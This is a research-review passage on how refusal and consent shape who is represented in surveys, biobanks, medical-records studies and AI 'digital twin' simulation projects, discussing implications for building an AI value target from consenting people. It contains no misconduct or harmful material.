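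In the survey's third round, in 2006 and 2007, four countries therefore approached people who had not taken part. *Measurement and adjustment of non-response bias based on non-response surveys* (Matsuo, Billiet and colleagues, 2010) analyzed the results from Belgium and Norway. When someone refused the full interview, Belgian interviewers offered seven questions on the doorstep instead, and 303 of 694 refusers answered them. Norway sent up to fifteen questions, mostly by post, several months after the main survey, and 242 of 800 people replied, including some whom interviewers had failed to reach the first time.

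The organizers chose the questions whose answers seemed, from earlier rounds, most likely to be skewed by missing people. Both countries asked about interest in politics, social activities, safety in the neighbourhood and attitudes to surveys. Norway also asked about trust in other people and in politicians, satisfaction with democracy, and immigration. Vasja Vehovar had found that in the first round, questions about attitudes to immigration and interest in politics were more prone to bias than most others.

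Matsuo and colleagues found systematic differences between people who had cooperated and those who had not, in both attitudes and demographic characteristics. The differences disappeared after the researchers weighted the cooperative respondents to resemble both groups combined. This is encouraging, but the weights were based partly on the same questions on which the groups had differed, so the differences on those questions were almost guaranteed to disappear. The researchers could not have made this adjustment without asking refusers about their attitudes.

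The follow-ups also missed some refusers. In Belgium 391 people refused a second time, and the Norwegian follow-up did not include the most determined refusers. People who distrust any official who comes to their door are likely to be in one of these groups, so the follow-ups provide the least evidence about the attitudes that lead people to refuse surveys in general.

Part of the apparent gap between respondents and non-respondents may come from asking the questions at a different time and in a different format. In Norway, some people who had taken part in the main survey later answered the short questionnaire too, and their answers were not completely consistent between the two.

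Norway also has an extreme case of mass refusal in a survey of values. The Norwegian Monitor has asked about people's values and habits every second year since 1985, and by 2013 its response rate had fallen to 4%. Hellevik (2023) explains in *Respondentbortfall og utvalgsskjevheter i Norsk Monitor* that people drop out in stages, because interviewers first question them by phone and then ask them to complete a long questionnaire by post.

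Ottar Hellevik, a political scientist who directed the research from 1984 to 2021, used the phone interviews from 2013 to see how the second stage changed the sample. About 3,800 people returned the questionnaire and 6,300 did not. The two groups' support for each political party differed by 0 to 2.5 percentage points, or 1.3 on average. Hellevik also compared changes in party support in the Monitor with changes in election results, and they showed the same tendency in 18 of 24 comparisons. He concluded that most of the survey's results were not biased, even at this rate of refusal.

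One exception was the right-wing populist Progress Party, which was underrepresented, particularly in 2009. Another was trade union membership. The Monitor's figures implied that Norway had 1.9 million union members, but the unions counted 1.6 million. The Monitor overestimated membership of the unions for professionals and graduates and underestimated membership of the largest general federation. This suggests that educated people were more willing to return the questionnaire, though some members may have named the wrong union.

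Hellevik's comparison of the two groups is good evidence about the second stage. But roughly nine in ten of the people selected had already been lost at the first stage, and that loss could be checked only against election results, official statistics and surveys with higher response rates. Such checks exist for votes and union membership, but there is no official count of how many Norwegians put family before career.

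### Volunteers in economic experiments

Many economics lab experiments measure social preferences (how much people care about what happens to others) by having participants divide real money. Economists worry that kind people are more likely to sign up, which would make the experiments exaggerate human kindness.

Experiments can measure refusers better than surveys can, because researchers can sometimes observe almost everyone before asking for volunteers. In *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?* (2013), Blair Cleave, Nikos Nikiforakis and Robert Slonim had 1,173 students play a trust game in class. In this game, one player receives money and can send some of it to another, the experimenter increases the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers later invited all the students to a separate laboratory experiment. Those who came did not differ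 significantly from the whole group in their social preferences or willingness to take risks.

In *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?* (2013), Armin Falk, Stephan Meier and Christian Zehnder used donation records from the University of Zurich, which regularly asks its students whether they want to give money to two social funds. Students who had given were no more likely than others to take part in experiments.

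In 2013, Jon Anderson, Stephen Burks and other economists extended the test beyond students. They ran experiments at a residential school for truck drivers, where taking part was so convenient that 91% of the trainees they asked agreed, leaving little room for self-selection. The trainees showed as much concern for others as adults from a nearby community who had volunteered in the usual way.

Money may explain these results. In *Self-selection into laboratory experiments* (2015), Johannes Abeler and Daniele Nosenzo sent new students different invitations to join a pool of participants. When the invitation did not mention payment, sign-ups fell by two-thirds. Appealing to students' willingness to help research did not change how many joined. The students recruited by each version had similar preferences in the laboratory.

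Some studies find that participants are representative, but in *Opting-in* (2013), Slonim and three colleagues found that laboratory participants had lower incomes, worked fewer hours and did volunteer work more often than the population they came from. A person can evidently be more likely to volunteer without being more generous in a game, which fits the suspicion that free time explains much of the volunteering gap.

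Survey experiments, which compare people's responses to different versions of a question or text, have also produced a null result. *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents* (2024) reports broadly similar effects among eager and reluctant participants in an American panel. However, two groups can react the same way to a change in what they read and still hold different opinions.

The null results on generosity deserve as much weight as the finding on volunteering. They are stronger in one respect, because the classroom study gave the same task to those who later volunteered and those who didn't. But most of the participants were students, and the experiments paid them. Answering an unpaid survey is a small act of volunteering, so it is unsurprising that people who volunteer more are more likely to do it.

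### What a 3% response rate means

Some of the best current evidence on what Americans think of AI comes from surveys that very few of the people originally approached end up answering. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* gives two response rates for a survey in June 2026. Of the 4,069 panel members whom Pew invited, 3,488 answered, or 86%. The cumulative response rate, which also counts everyone lost while Pew was building the panel, was 3%. The figure comes from multiplying four rates:

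| Stage | Share who continue | Remaining from 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 |
| Agree to join the panel | 74% | 89 |
| Are still active in June 2026 | 40% | 36 |
| Answer the June survey | 86% | 31 |

Only some of the other 97% refused. Some never opened the letter, and others joined the panel years ago and later stopped taking part. Even in June, 413 of the 581 invited members who didn't complete the survey never logged on or never came to the phone. Only 166 logged on or answered and then stopped, which counts as refusal under the standard codes.

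The 3% response rate doesn't mean the results are wrong. With 97% of people missing, the bias before weighting is almost as large as the difference between them and the people who answered. If 50% of respondents worry about AI but only 45% of the people who didn't answer do, the unweighted result is nearly 5 points too high. If 50% of the people who didn't answer also worry, the result is exactly right.

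There is some reason to think the gap on AI is modest. Pew lost most people at recruitment, before it had asked them anything about AI, so their opinion of AI can hardly have been their main reason for declining. But people who dislike computers may avoid a panel that works mainly online, and they may also dislike AI. Pew interviewed 126 people by phone and weights its results by how often people use the internet, which should reduce this problem. It also weights by party, religion, confirmed votes in the 2024 election, and by volunteering, the characteristic on which willing respondents are known to be unusual.

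Pew's reported margin of error of ±1.8 points doesn't cover any remaining difference between the 3% who responded and everyone else, and no election or census measures how worried people really are about AI. Pew's February survey for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) drew on the same panel and also had a cumulative response rate of 3%. The two surveys would share any bias in that panel, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either was right.

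### Which values seem most and least affected

Refusal appears to bias survey estimates of civic involvement most. Studies in different countries, using different methods, have overrepresented volunteers and people interested in politics, and the gap in volunteering persists within demographic groups. Taking part in a survey is a mild form of civic involvement, so people who are already involved are more likely to agree. The same reasoning applies to views on privacy and other values that would affect whether someone agrees to be simulated, but the surveys provide little direct evidence on these because the people who feel most strongly about them are the hardest to question in a follow-up.

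Attitudes to immigration, trust and party loyalty come next. The gaps in party loyalty are usually a few points, and their direction has changed within a few years, so a project could not safely assume that the people missing from its sample favour a particular party. An error of a few points would matter only where agreement was already close to the coherence threshold.

Generosity towards strangers and the extremity of political opinions seem to differ least between people who take part in surveys and people who don't. Among people researchers could measure in advance, those who then took part were about as generous, and held about as extreme opinions, as those who did not. The evidence on generosity comes mostly from paid students, and the evidence on extremity comes from people who had already agreed to one interview.

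## What do biobanks and medical-records research show about people who decline?

People who decline to join medical studies tend to be poorer, less educated and in worse health than people who join. Some of these gaps are much wider than those survey researchers usually find. But who declines depends on how researchers ask. When a study includes everyone who doesn't object, few people object, and there is little sign that those who do are poorer or less educated than everyone else.

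Medical researchers have an advantage over pollsters because they can use official death and cancer registers to compare participants with the whole population over time, without asking refusers anything. The registers don't record people's values, so this evidence is only indirectly relevant to simulation.

### UK Biobank's healthy volunteers

A biobank stores biological samples and health information for future research. UK Biobank recruited its members between 2006 and 2010 by writing to 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who were registered with Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres. Of these, 503,317 (5.45%) consented and came to a centre.

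UK Biobank had permission to keep a few facts about the people who did not join, such as their age, sex and neighbourhood. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) uses these facts to compare non-participants with participants. About 9% of people in their sixties took part, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44. The rate was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived, and women were somewhat more likely to take part than men.

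For more personal characteristics, Fry and colleagues had to compare participants with national surveys and the census:

| | UK Biobank | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 45–54 who smoke | 15% | 22% |
| Women aged 45–54 who smoke | 11% | 20% |
| Women aged 45–54 who are obese | 23% | 32% |
| Men aged 45–54 who report cardiovascular disease | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| People aged 50–64 who own their home outright | 57% | 41% |

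At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among UK Biobank participants was 46.2% lower than in the general population for men and 55.5% lower for women. New cancers were 11.8% less common in men and 18.1% less common in women. Epidemiologists call this pattern the healthy-volunteer effect. Prostate cancer was more common among participants, and Fry and colleagues suggest this is because health-conscious men are more likely to be tested for it.

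These figures compare participants with everyone, not just with people who declined, but the two comparisons are close because nearly 95% of the people invited did not take part. A bigger problem is that many of those who did not take part may never have considered the invitation, and others were probably too ill to travel to a centre. Such illness would explain part of the gap in deaths even if both groups were equally willing to help.

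A halved death rate would also matter less for a value target than it sounds. If 2% of an age group die in a year but only 1% of participants do, the participants' rate is half as high, but the difference is only one percentage point. A coherence threshold depends on percentage points, so the 16-point gap in home ownership better indicates how far a consenting sample could mislead an AI.

Selection continues after people join. According to *Genetic influence on within-person longitudinal change in anthropometric traits* (2024), UK Biobank members who came back for repeat measurements had a death rate about 70% lower than members who came only once. Some of that difference may be because members died or fell ill before they could return. Still, a simulation project that invited people back to check or update their models might end up with a much narrower group than first agreed.

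### Does a skewed sample still show what causes what?

Fry and colleagues accept that UK Biobank is a poor guide to how common a disease is, but they argue that it can still show how one thing affects another if it includes enough people of each kind. For example, to learn whether smoking damages the heart, researchers need plenty of smokers and non-smokers, but the proportion of each doesn't matter.

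Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) tested this argument in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*. They compared UK Biobank with 18 English and Scottish health surveys, which had an average response rate of 68%, and linked both to the same death registers. In UK Biobank, people who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of people who had never smoked, compared with 1.99 times in the surveys. The associations for other risk factors also matched closely, and Batty and colleagues concluded that relationships found in UK Biobank appear to hold for the general population.

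However, selection can make unrelated things look connected. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but if you look only at tosses where the bell rings and see that one coin shows tails, you know the other shows heads.

Consent can act like the bell. Suppose half of a thousand people had a strict religious upbringing and half oppose extending human lives, and the two are unrelated, so that each combination contains 250 people. Suppose also that each makes people more wary of being simulated:

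| | People | Consent rate | Consenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250 | 80% | 200 |
| Strict upbringing only | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| Opposed to life extension only | 250 | 50% | 125 |
| Both | 250 | 20% | 50 |

Among consenters, 50 of the 175 with a strict upbringing (29%) oppose life extension, compared with 125 of the other 325 (38%). A strict upbringing has no effect on people's views of life extension, but it appears to make them more favorable because someone who has one motive for refusing and consents anyway is less likely to have the other.

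Epidemiologists call this collider bias, because two causes "collide" in the thing they both influence. Its size depends on how the causes combine. Take the odds of opposing life extension among people with a strict upbringing, and divide them by the odds among everyone else. In the whole population this odds ratio is 1, meaning no relationship. Among consenters it equals the true ratio multiplied by

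(consent rate with both × consent rate with neither) / (consent rate with the first only × consent rate with the second only)

which here is (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.64. If 31.25% of the people with both motives had consented instead of 20%, the factor would have been exactly 1 and the false relationship would have vanished. It also vanishes if only one of the two characteristics affects consent. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* (2025) examines this dependence, and mentions a medical puzzle that collider bias might explain: among people with chronic diseases, obesity often appears to lower the risk of death.

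Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, smokers seemed less likely to be infected. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (2020) shows that how people were selected into the data could have made smoking look strongly protective even if it wasn't.

To see how large such errors might be, Munafò and colleagues simulated a population of nine million, of whom about 500,000 joined a study. A genetic score influenced a trait, and both the trait and an unrelated outcome influenced who joined. The researchers then tested for a relationship between the score and the outcome among participants. With fairly strong selection and a score that explained 4% of the variation in the trait, the 95% confidence interval excluded the correct answer of zero in all 100 runs. The false effect was only about 0.006 standard deviations, and it looked certain only because the study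 was so large, as in Meng's big data paradox.

They also found a possible case in real data. The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC) has followed families in south-west England since the early 1990s. Across the full study, mothers' education was unrelated to a genetic score for smoking. In a smaller group whose members had given DNA at several visits, mothers with degrees had higher smoking scores. Smokers had tended to drop out of this group and graduates had tended to stay, which would be expected to produce this false relationship. But the result comes from only 791 people and is barely statistically significant.

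Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023), in *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, provide stronger evidence. They compared correlations among UK Biobank members with those in the Health Survey for England, a much more representative study:

| Correlation between | Health Survey for England | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|
| Employment status and overall health | −0.25 | −0.06 |
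| Overall health and age | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Household size and income | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Employment status and income | −0.25 | −0.35 |

Selection weakened two of these relationships and strengthened the other two, so a researcher could not have guessed the direction of the error. When Schoeler and colleagues weighted UK Biobank to resemble the population, most of their genetic results changed in size rather than direction. For example, the estimated genetic overlap between insomnia and risk-taking rose from 0.02 to 0.31. Only 5 of the 153 pairs of traits showed a statistically significant difference. Results for education, diet and smoking changed most, and those for physical measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol changed least.

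Another group of researchers applied weights of this kind to relationships between demographic characteristics. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (2026) reports that nearly all of these relationships were biased and some reversed direction.

The two sides have mostly tested different relationships. Batty and colleagues studied risk factors for death such as smoking, which has a large and mostly biological effect on the heart. Schoeler and colleagues found the worst distortions in social and behavioural traits, which also influence who volunteers. Values are traits of this kind, so the reassuring result about smoking is weak evidence that simulating only consenting people would represent values accurately.

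Whether false relationships would damage a value target depends on how the project extrapolates. If it had a faithful model of each person's mind, it could give the model new information and see what that person came to want, without statistics about other people. A cruder project would use its consenters to estimate how upbringing or knowledge shapes values, then use those estimates to predict what people would think under better conditions. In the example, it would conclude that a strict upbringing makes people more favourable to life extension. If it then estimated what those people would have wanted without that upbringing, it would wrongly predict opposition.

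### Genes and the willingness to take part

Geneticists usually study a trait by comparing people who have it with people who don't. They can't study participation in UK Biobank this way, because it has no DNA from people who didn't join. In *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes*, Benonisdottir and Kong (2023) got around this by studying pairs of relatives who had both joined.

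When two siblings both take part in a study, they have inherited the same DNA from a parent at some points in the genome and different DNA at others. A genetic variant that makes people more likely to volunteer should be more common in the shared stretches, because each of those is carried by two participants rather than one. Benonisdottir and Kong made this comparison in 16,668 pairs of siblings, and a similar one in 4,427 pairs of parents and children, then combined the results into a genetic score for participation.

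The score predicted other traits, but very weakly. Among UK Biobank members who were not closely related, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.03 standard deviations more education and a body mass index 0.02 standard deviations lower. The score explained about 0.1% of the variation in education.

Participants can differ markedly from everyone else even when a score has only small effects. Benonisdottir and Kong estimate that genetic differences account for 12.5% of the variation in people's underlying inclination to join UK Biobank. Because the biobank recruited only one person in eighteen, this implies that participants average 0.72 standard deviations above the population on the genetic part of that inclination.

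The genetic influences on joining overlap with those on education, with a correlation of 0.37, but most of the genetic influence on joining is separate. Schoeler and colleagues report a much higher correlation of 0.85, but they estimated each person's probability of joining partly from education, so some of that overlap was built in. If the lower figure is nearer the truth, a project that corrected for education would leave much of the self-selection in place. Benonisdottir and Kong suggest treating willingness to take part as a trait in its own right, whose effect can accumulate as people pass through successive voluntary stages.

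Genetic research on people who had already joined UK Biobank found a similar pattern. In up to 451,306 members, geneticists found 32 variants linked to completing optional parts of the study, such as a mental health questionnaire. They estimated that about five more years of education raised the odds of completing that questionnaire by 78%, whereas a doubled genetic risk of schizophrenia lowered them by only 3%. Largely the same genetic influences predicted who stayed in ALSPAC, a separate study, so separate simulation projects could have the same bias.

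Personality is the closest these studies come to measuring values. *Exploring the association of genetic factors with participation* (2018) reports that ALSPAC families with higher genetic scores for agreeableness and openness were more likely to keep taking part, while those with higher scores for neuroticism and depression were less likely to. A target built from consenters might therefore lean towards the wishes of cooperative and curious people. But a genetic score is a crude measure of personality, and the classroom experiments on generosity found no such tendency among students who volunteered.

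### Opting in and opting out

UK Biobank used an opt-in rule and included only people who actively agreed. Under an opt-out rule, researchers include everyone who does not object. The choice of rule can change how many people are missing and what kind of people they are.

de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies in which researchers asked to reuse people's medical records. On average 84% of people agreed in the 13 purely opt-in studies, compared with 96.8% in the only purely opt-out one. The opt-in average hides an enormous range, from 19% to 99%. Requests by post did worst, at 57%, while 86% agreed when someone asked in person or by phone.

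The remaining study is the most informative because it randomly assigned people to opt-in or opt-out. Researchers in South Australia wanted to link infants' vaccination records with hospital records, and wrote to 1,129 mothers. Only 21% agreed under opt-in, while 95.6% stayed in under opt-out, where 25 of 565 mothers objected.

Since the two groups were alike, about 25 of the 564 mothers in the opt-in group would presumably have objected too if silence had counted as consent. Yet 444 of them were left out because they didn't reply. The great majority of those 444 had no objection strong enough to make them post a form or phone. An opt-in project that counted everyone who didn't reply as a refuser would greatly exaggerate the opposition to its plans.

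Non-response was related to education and income, though. In the opt-in group, mothers with a university education were 3.4 times as likely to consent as those who had left school by about 16, and those with the highest incomes were twice as likely to consent as those with the lowest. In the opt-out group, neither education nor income made a significant difference.

In the six opt-in studies that adequately compared consenters with everyone else, people with more education, higher incomes and better health were generally more likely to agree, though several comparisons found no difference. de Man and colleagues conclude that consenters are more often male, but only one of the four studies that checked found this. In a New Zealand breast cancer register, the cancer had spread in 13% of the women who did not consent and 3% of those who did. This gap is hard to interpret because the records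 don't separate women who declined from women who were never asked.

Junghans, Feder and colleagues (2005), in *Recruiting patients to medical research*, compared opt-in and opt-out recruitment for a study that required a clinic visit. They randomly assigned 510 English patients with angina, chest pain caused by heart disease, to one of the two methods. Opt-in patients had to return a card or phone the researchers. The researchers phoned opt-out patients after two weeks unless they had declined. About 38% of the opt-in group and 50% of the opt-out group came to the clinic.

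The opt-in rule also recruited healthier patients. Angina seriously limited the activities of 9% of them, compared with 20% of opt-out patients, and 69% were being treated for it, compared with 82%. Junghans and colleagues think that sicker people were willing to help but found responding a burden. The phone call may explain much of the difference, because only the opt-out group received one without asking for it. Junghans and colleagues considered whether the call had pressured people into agreeing, but opt-out patients were no more likely than opt-in patients to miss their appointments.

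Smaller trials give mixed results. *Impact of privacy legislation on the number and characteristics of people* (2006), an Australian trial with 152 patients, recruited 47% of those asked to opt in. *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* (2026), a review, estimates that opt-out recruited 19 percentage points more in that trial, with a margin of error from 3 to 35 points. But *Behavioral Economic Framing for Enrollment and Retention of Patients* (2025) found no significant difference between opt-in and opt-out invitations to remote blood pressure monitoring.

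The rule seems to matter most when taking part requires nothing further:

| Trial | What taking part involved | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australian mothers | Nothing, as researchers linked existing records | 21% | 96% |
| English angina patients | A clinic visit with tests | 38% | 50% |
| Blood pressure patients | Remote monitoring | 34% | 38% |

These trials differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. It makes sense, though, because researchers can treat a lack of reply as permission to read someone's file, but a clinic visit requires the person to show up. A project that built its simulations from existing records could change its consent rate enormously by switching between opt-in and opt-out rules, while one that needed long interviews probably could not.

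An opt-out rule can bring back people who were too busy, ill or indifferent to reply to an opt-in request, but it would not remove the bias that comes from real objections. Suppose that 50 people in a thousand object to being simulated, and that all 50 believe minds should stay private. Another 190 people share this belief but don't object, so 24% of the thousand hold it. Under opt-in, suppose 200 of the 950 non-objectors consent, for reasons unrelated to privacy. About 40 of them, or 20%, will hold the belief. Under opt-out, all 950 stay in, and 20% of them hold it too. The consent rate has risen from 20% to 95%, but the refusal bias is still minus 4 points because both rules lose every objector.

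Some people can neither consent nor opt out. In a study of emergency patients, *Acute Care Research Requires an Adapted Consent Procedure* (2026), 4% of those who consented for themselves at the outset went on to intensive care, compared with 8% of all patients, including those who joined by opt-out, through a relative or by consenting later. Accepting only immediate personal consent would have halved the apparent rate of intensive care admission.

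Junghans and colleagues recommend opt-out as the default for studies that pose little risk. It would be hard to show that a detailed simulation of somebody's mind poses little risk, especially if the simulation might be a person. A mother's failure to answer a letter about vaccination records is also very weak evidence that she would accept being copied.

### The NHS opt-outs of 2021

Since 2018, England has had a national opt-out that lets patients stop the NHS from using their confidential records for research and planning. According to NHS England's *national data opt out* page, the choice stands unless the patient changes it, and it continues to apply after death.

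On 12 May 2021 the government announced a plan to collect patient records from family doctors in England in one central database. The database would use codes instead of names, but many people thought the plan lacked openness, and campaigners urged patients to opt out before a deadline of 23 June. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found in *NHS national data opt-outs* that 1,339,862 more people opted out between the end of May and the end of June, raising the share of patients who had opted out from 2.77% to 4.97%. By November the share had reached only 5.39%, so most of the year's increase came in June.

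The people who opted out differed from those who had not joined UK Biobank. Opt-out rates had no clear relationship with area deprivation. They were highest among people in their thirties, at 6.4%, and lowest among children under ten, at 1.4%. Women were more likely than men to opt out (5.5% against 4.4%), although they had also been more likely to join UK Biobank. Both joining and opting out require a person to read about the matter and act, which may help explain why women did both more often.

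Opt-out rates varied more by area than by age or sex. By the end of June, 2.3% of patients in Doncaster had opted out, compared with 11.4% in Oldham. Some of these differences dated back to an earlier NHS database plan that had collapsed for lack of public trust. Tazare and colleagues could not explain the differences because they had only totals for each age group, sex and area. The opt-out prevents researchers from seeing the medical records of people who use it.

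People's own reports of opting out are unreliable, which limits what surveys can show about those who decline. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* describes people who say they have opted out as more confident than average that the NHS protects their data (64% against 52%). It also reports that 41% of people who feel comfortable about the use of their data have opted out, which is implausible given official counts of around 5%. Women in the survey reported opting out less than men, while official figures show the reverse. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) puts the share of people who believe they have opted out at 20%. Many of them are probably mistaken, so their attitudes reveal little about people who actually opted out.

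medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, also denies that opt-outs have harmed research. If they had, it argues, researchers using pandemic data would have noticed and complained loudly. For national averages this is persuasive, because so few people are missing. Tazare and colleagues are more worried about relationships. If people with anxiety and people with a rare cancer were both unusually likely to opt out, for example, the remaining records could show a false connection between the two conditions. Researchers might not notice, since they would need the missing records to check.

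### From health to values

The effects of effort and inertia should carry over fairly directly to simulation. If a project recruits by letter and expects people to fill in forms and sit through interviews, it will probably lose people with less education, less money and worse health, whatever they think about AI. Some of their values will differ because of their circumstances. People in constant pain may put more weight on relieving it than healthy volunteers do, and tenants may see property rights differently from homeowners.

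Errors in a value target could be smaller or larger than the healthy-volunteer effect, in which volunteers die at half the normal rate. Illness can physically prevent someone from reaching a clinic, but opposing life extension doesn't prevent anyone from signing a form.

Objections would probably also play a larger part in simulation than in medical research. Fewer than one in twenty of the South Australian mothers said no, but they were deciding about vaccination records rather than a copy of anyone's mind.

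The NHS opt-outs may be the nearest medical parallel, since people were reacting to news about who would hold their information and what might happen to it. The share who refused nearly doubled in a month, though people's medical histories can hardly have changed in that time. If a simulation project sent its invitations just after a scandal at an AI company, it could end up with a different extrapolation base, and perhaps a different value target, than if it had asked the same people a few weeks earlier.

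## Who agrees to be simulated by an AI?

Most of the people researchers have simulated with AI so far had already joined a survey panel or a website for paid studies. The researchers don't report how many people declined, so the consent rate is unknown. In the best-documented project, people who dropped out were slightly more conservative and religious than those who stayed. Research on similar requests suggests that trust in researchers and skill with computers also affect who takes part.

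These simulations are the closest existing test of a value target built from people who consent, but they are much simpler. Each one is a language model that imitates a person from notes and predicts how they would answer a survey question today. It doesn't extrapolate their values. Someone who agrees to be imitated this way might well refuse to have their mind copied in detail.

### A thousand simulated Americans

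*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and then about topics such as race and experiences of arrest. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

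To simulate someone, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 that person's interview transcript and survey answers, leaving out the answers it had to predict. The model matched 72.8% of people's answers to the General Social Survey. Always picking the most common answer would have matched 59.3%, and participants matched 79.5% of their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

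The researchers spent more than six months working out the consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told people that the data would go into AI models that imitate their behaviour, that other academics might use those models, and that full anonymity was hard to achieve. They also warned that the models might become more powerful and infer more than was possible at the time. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the researchers have promised to honour deletion requests for 25 years. This consent request is much closer to what a simulation project would have to ask than a request for a survey interview or a blood sample, though it covers only academic use.

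Bovitz, a recruitment firm, found the participants through an opt-in online panel, which consists of people who have volunteered to take part in research. They earned $60 for the first session and $30 for the second, plus a possible bonus. Bovitz used quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party to make the sample resemble the American population, but some gaps remained:

| | Simulated sample | Target |
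|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35.3% | 27.0% |
| No high-school degree | 2.3% | 10.6% |
| Women | 56.4% | 50.9% |

The sample contained about 24 people without a high-school degree, when it should have had about 112. Those 24 may also be unusual, since they were willing to spend two hours telling an AI about their lives.

Even if a polling firm fills its quota of Republicans exactly, refusals can skew the sample unnoticed, because the Republicans who accept may differ from those who decline. This may have happened in the 2020 polls.

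Park and colleagues don't say how many people Bovitz invited or how many of them declined. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first session and 1,052 of them, or 72%, finished the second. The researchers compared the people who stayed with 416 who did not:

| | Stayed | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, including leaners | 47.1% | 40.6% |
| Republicans, including leaners | 34.9% | 41.1% |
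| Men | 43.6% | 51.0% |
| Family income under $10,000 | 24.2% | 31.2% |
| Hispanic | 13.5% | 17.1% |

The dropouts also gave somewhat more religious and socially conservative survey answers and scored higher on extraversion. These differences are small. The share of Democrats differed by 6.5 points between the two groups, so losing 28% of the participants raised it by only 1.8 points. Most of the surplus of Democrats therefore probably arose earlier, through who belongs to the panel, whom Bovitz invited or who declined.

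Like other panel dropouts, these people are an imperfect guide to those who refuse from the start. Some may have been careless rather than reluctant. On 12 questions that checked whether people understood the money games, they gave the expected answer to 7.4 on average, compared with 8.5 for those who stayed.

Park and colleagues also simulated 415 of the dropouts. The dropouts' consent allowed this, because failing to return did not count as withdrawing. A project setting an AI's goals would have to decide whether people who stop replying still belong in the extrapolation base.

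### How many times can people decline?

The polling company Gallup has begun with a better sample, the Gallup Panel. This is a probability panel, meaning that Gallup picks people at random and invites them instead of letting volunteers sign up. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe a partnership with Simile, a company founded by three of the researchers behind the Stanford simulations. From autumn 2025, about 1,000 panel members gave in-depth interviews, which Gallup and Simile used to build AI agents that predict how each person would answer new questions.

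Random invitations remove one kind of self-selection, but people can still decline at several later points. To end up as one of Gallup's agents, a person must:

1. respond to the first invitation
2. join the panel
3. stay in it
4. agree to a long interview
5. finish the interview

The Stanford participants, who had volunteered for their panel, had to return for a second session as well, and they can still withdraw.

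Marlar and Ritter don't report how many panel members declined the interview. Pew's probability panel keeps about 36 active members for every thousand people it first approaches. If Gallup's panel is similar and half its members would agree to an interview, approaching a thousand people would yield about 18 simulations.

A slight reluctance can add up if it recurs at every stage. Suppose 40% of people hold some value, and these people are 90% as likely as everyone else to continue at each of the five stages. By the end they are 59% as likely to remain, and 28% of the simulated people hold the value. A ratio of 90% is realistic for one stage, since Republicans in the Stanford study were 91% as likely as Democrats to return for the second session. We don't know whether the same people are reluctant at every stage, but the genetic evidence from UK Biobank suggests that willingness to take part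 is fairly general.

Gallup says it won't use simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion. Its early results for the whole population were close enough to real answers to justify more work, particularly on questions related to the interview topics. Marlar and Ritter also suggest that agents might one day model the responses of hard-to-reach groups. That seems optimistic, because these groups are also the least likely to have given the interviews the agents need.

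People's attitudes to AI may influence whether they take part even before they learn about the simulation. The Stanford researchers told participants before the interview that the interviewer was an AI, so anyone who dislikes talking to machines had a reason to leave. In a separate project, Gallup has tested AI phone interviews with more than half a million call attempts on four continents. In *Gallup Launches Research on AI Phone Interviewing*, Marlar and Leon say the "central question" is whether people who agree to these interviews differ from those who decline, but they don't yet answer it. They say that many American respondents rated the experience positively, but those ratings don't cover the people who hung up.

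A third project shows how hard it can be to withdraw consent. For *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 2,509 who completed the first of four questionnaires, 2,058 (82%) completed all four. The researchers then published the data so that anyone could build digital twins, their term for simulations of specific people, and others have downloaded it about 15,000 times. A participant who changed their mind could ask the researchers to delete their answers, but could hardly track down every copy.

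### Do people want a digital twin?

The most direct evidence on willingness to be simulated comes from people who have tried it. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025), 88 American crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, answered questions to train their own digital twins. Each twin then filled in part of another survey for its worker, who could compare its answers with their own.

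About 37% were comfortable sharing data to make the twin more accurate, and 31% were uncomfortable. In addition, 49% were interested in using a twin in future, 28% were unsure, and 23% said they were unlikely to use one. Only 6% fully trusted the twin, and 25% did not trust it at all. One worker's only worry was whether the model could "truly represent me".

These workers were probably more favourable to a twin than the general public, since they had already agreed to test one. More than half relied on crowd work as their main income, and Chan and colleagues presented the twin as a way to save them time on repetitive surveys. A project to set an AI's values would not save people time in this way. If nearly a third of this group felt uncomfortable sharing their data, a consent rate close to 100% among the public seems unlikely.

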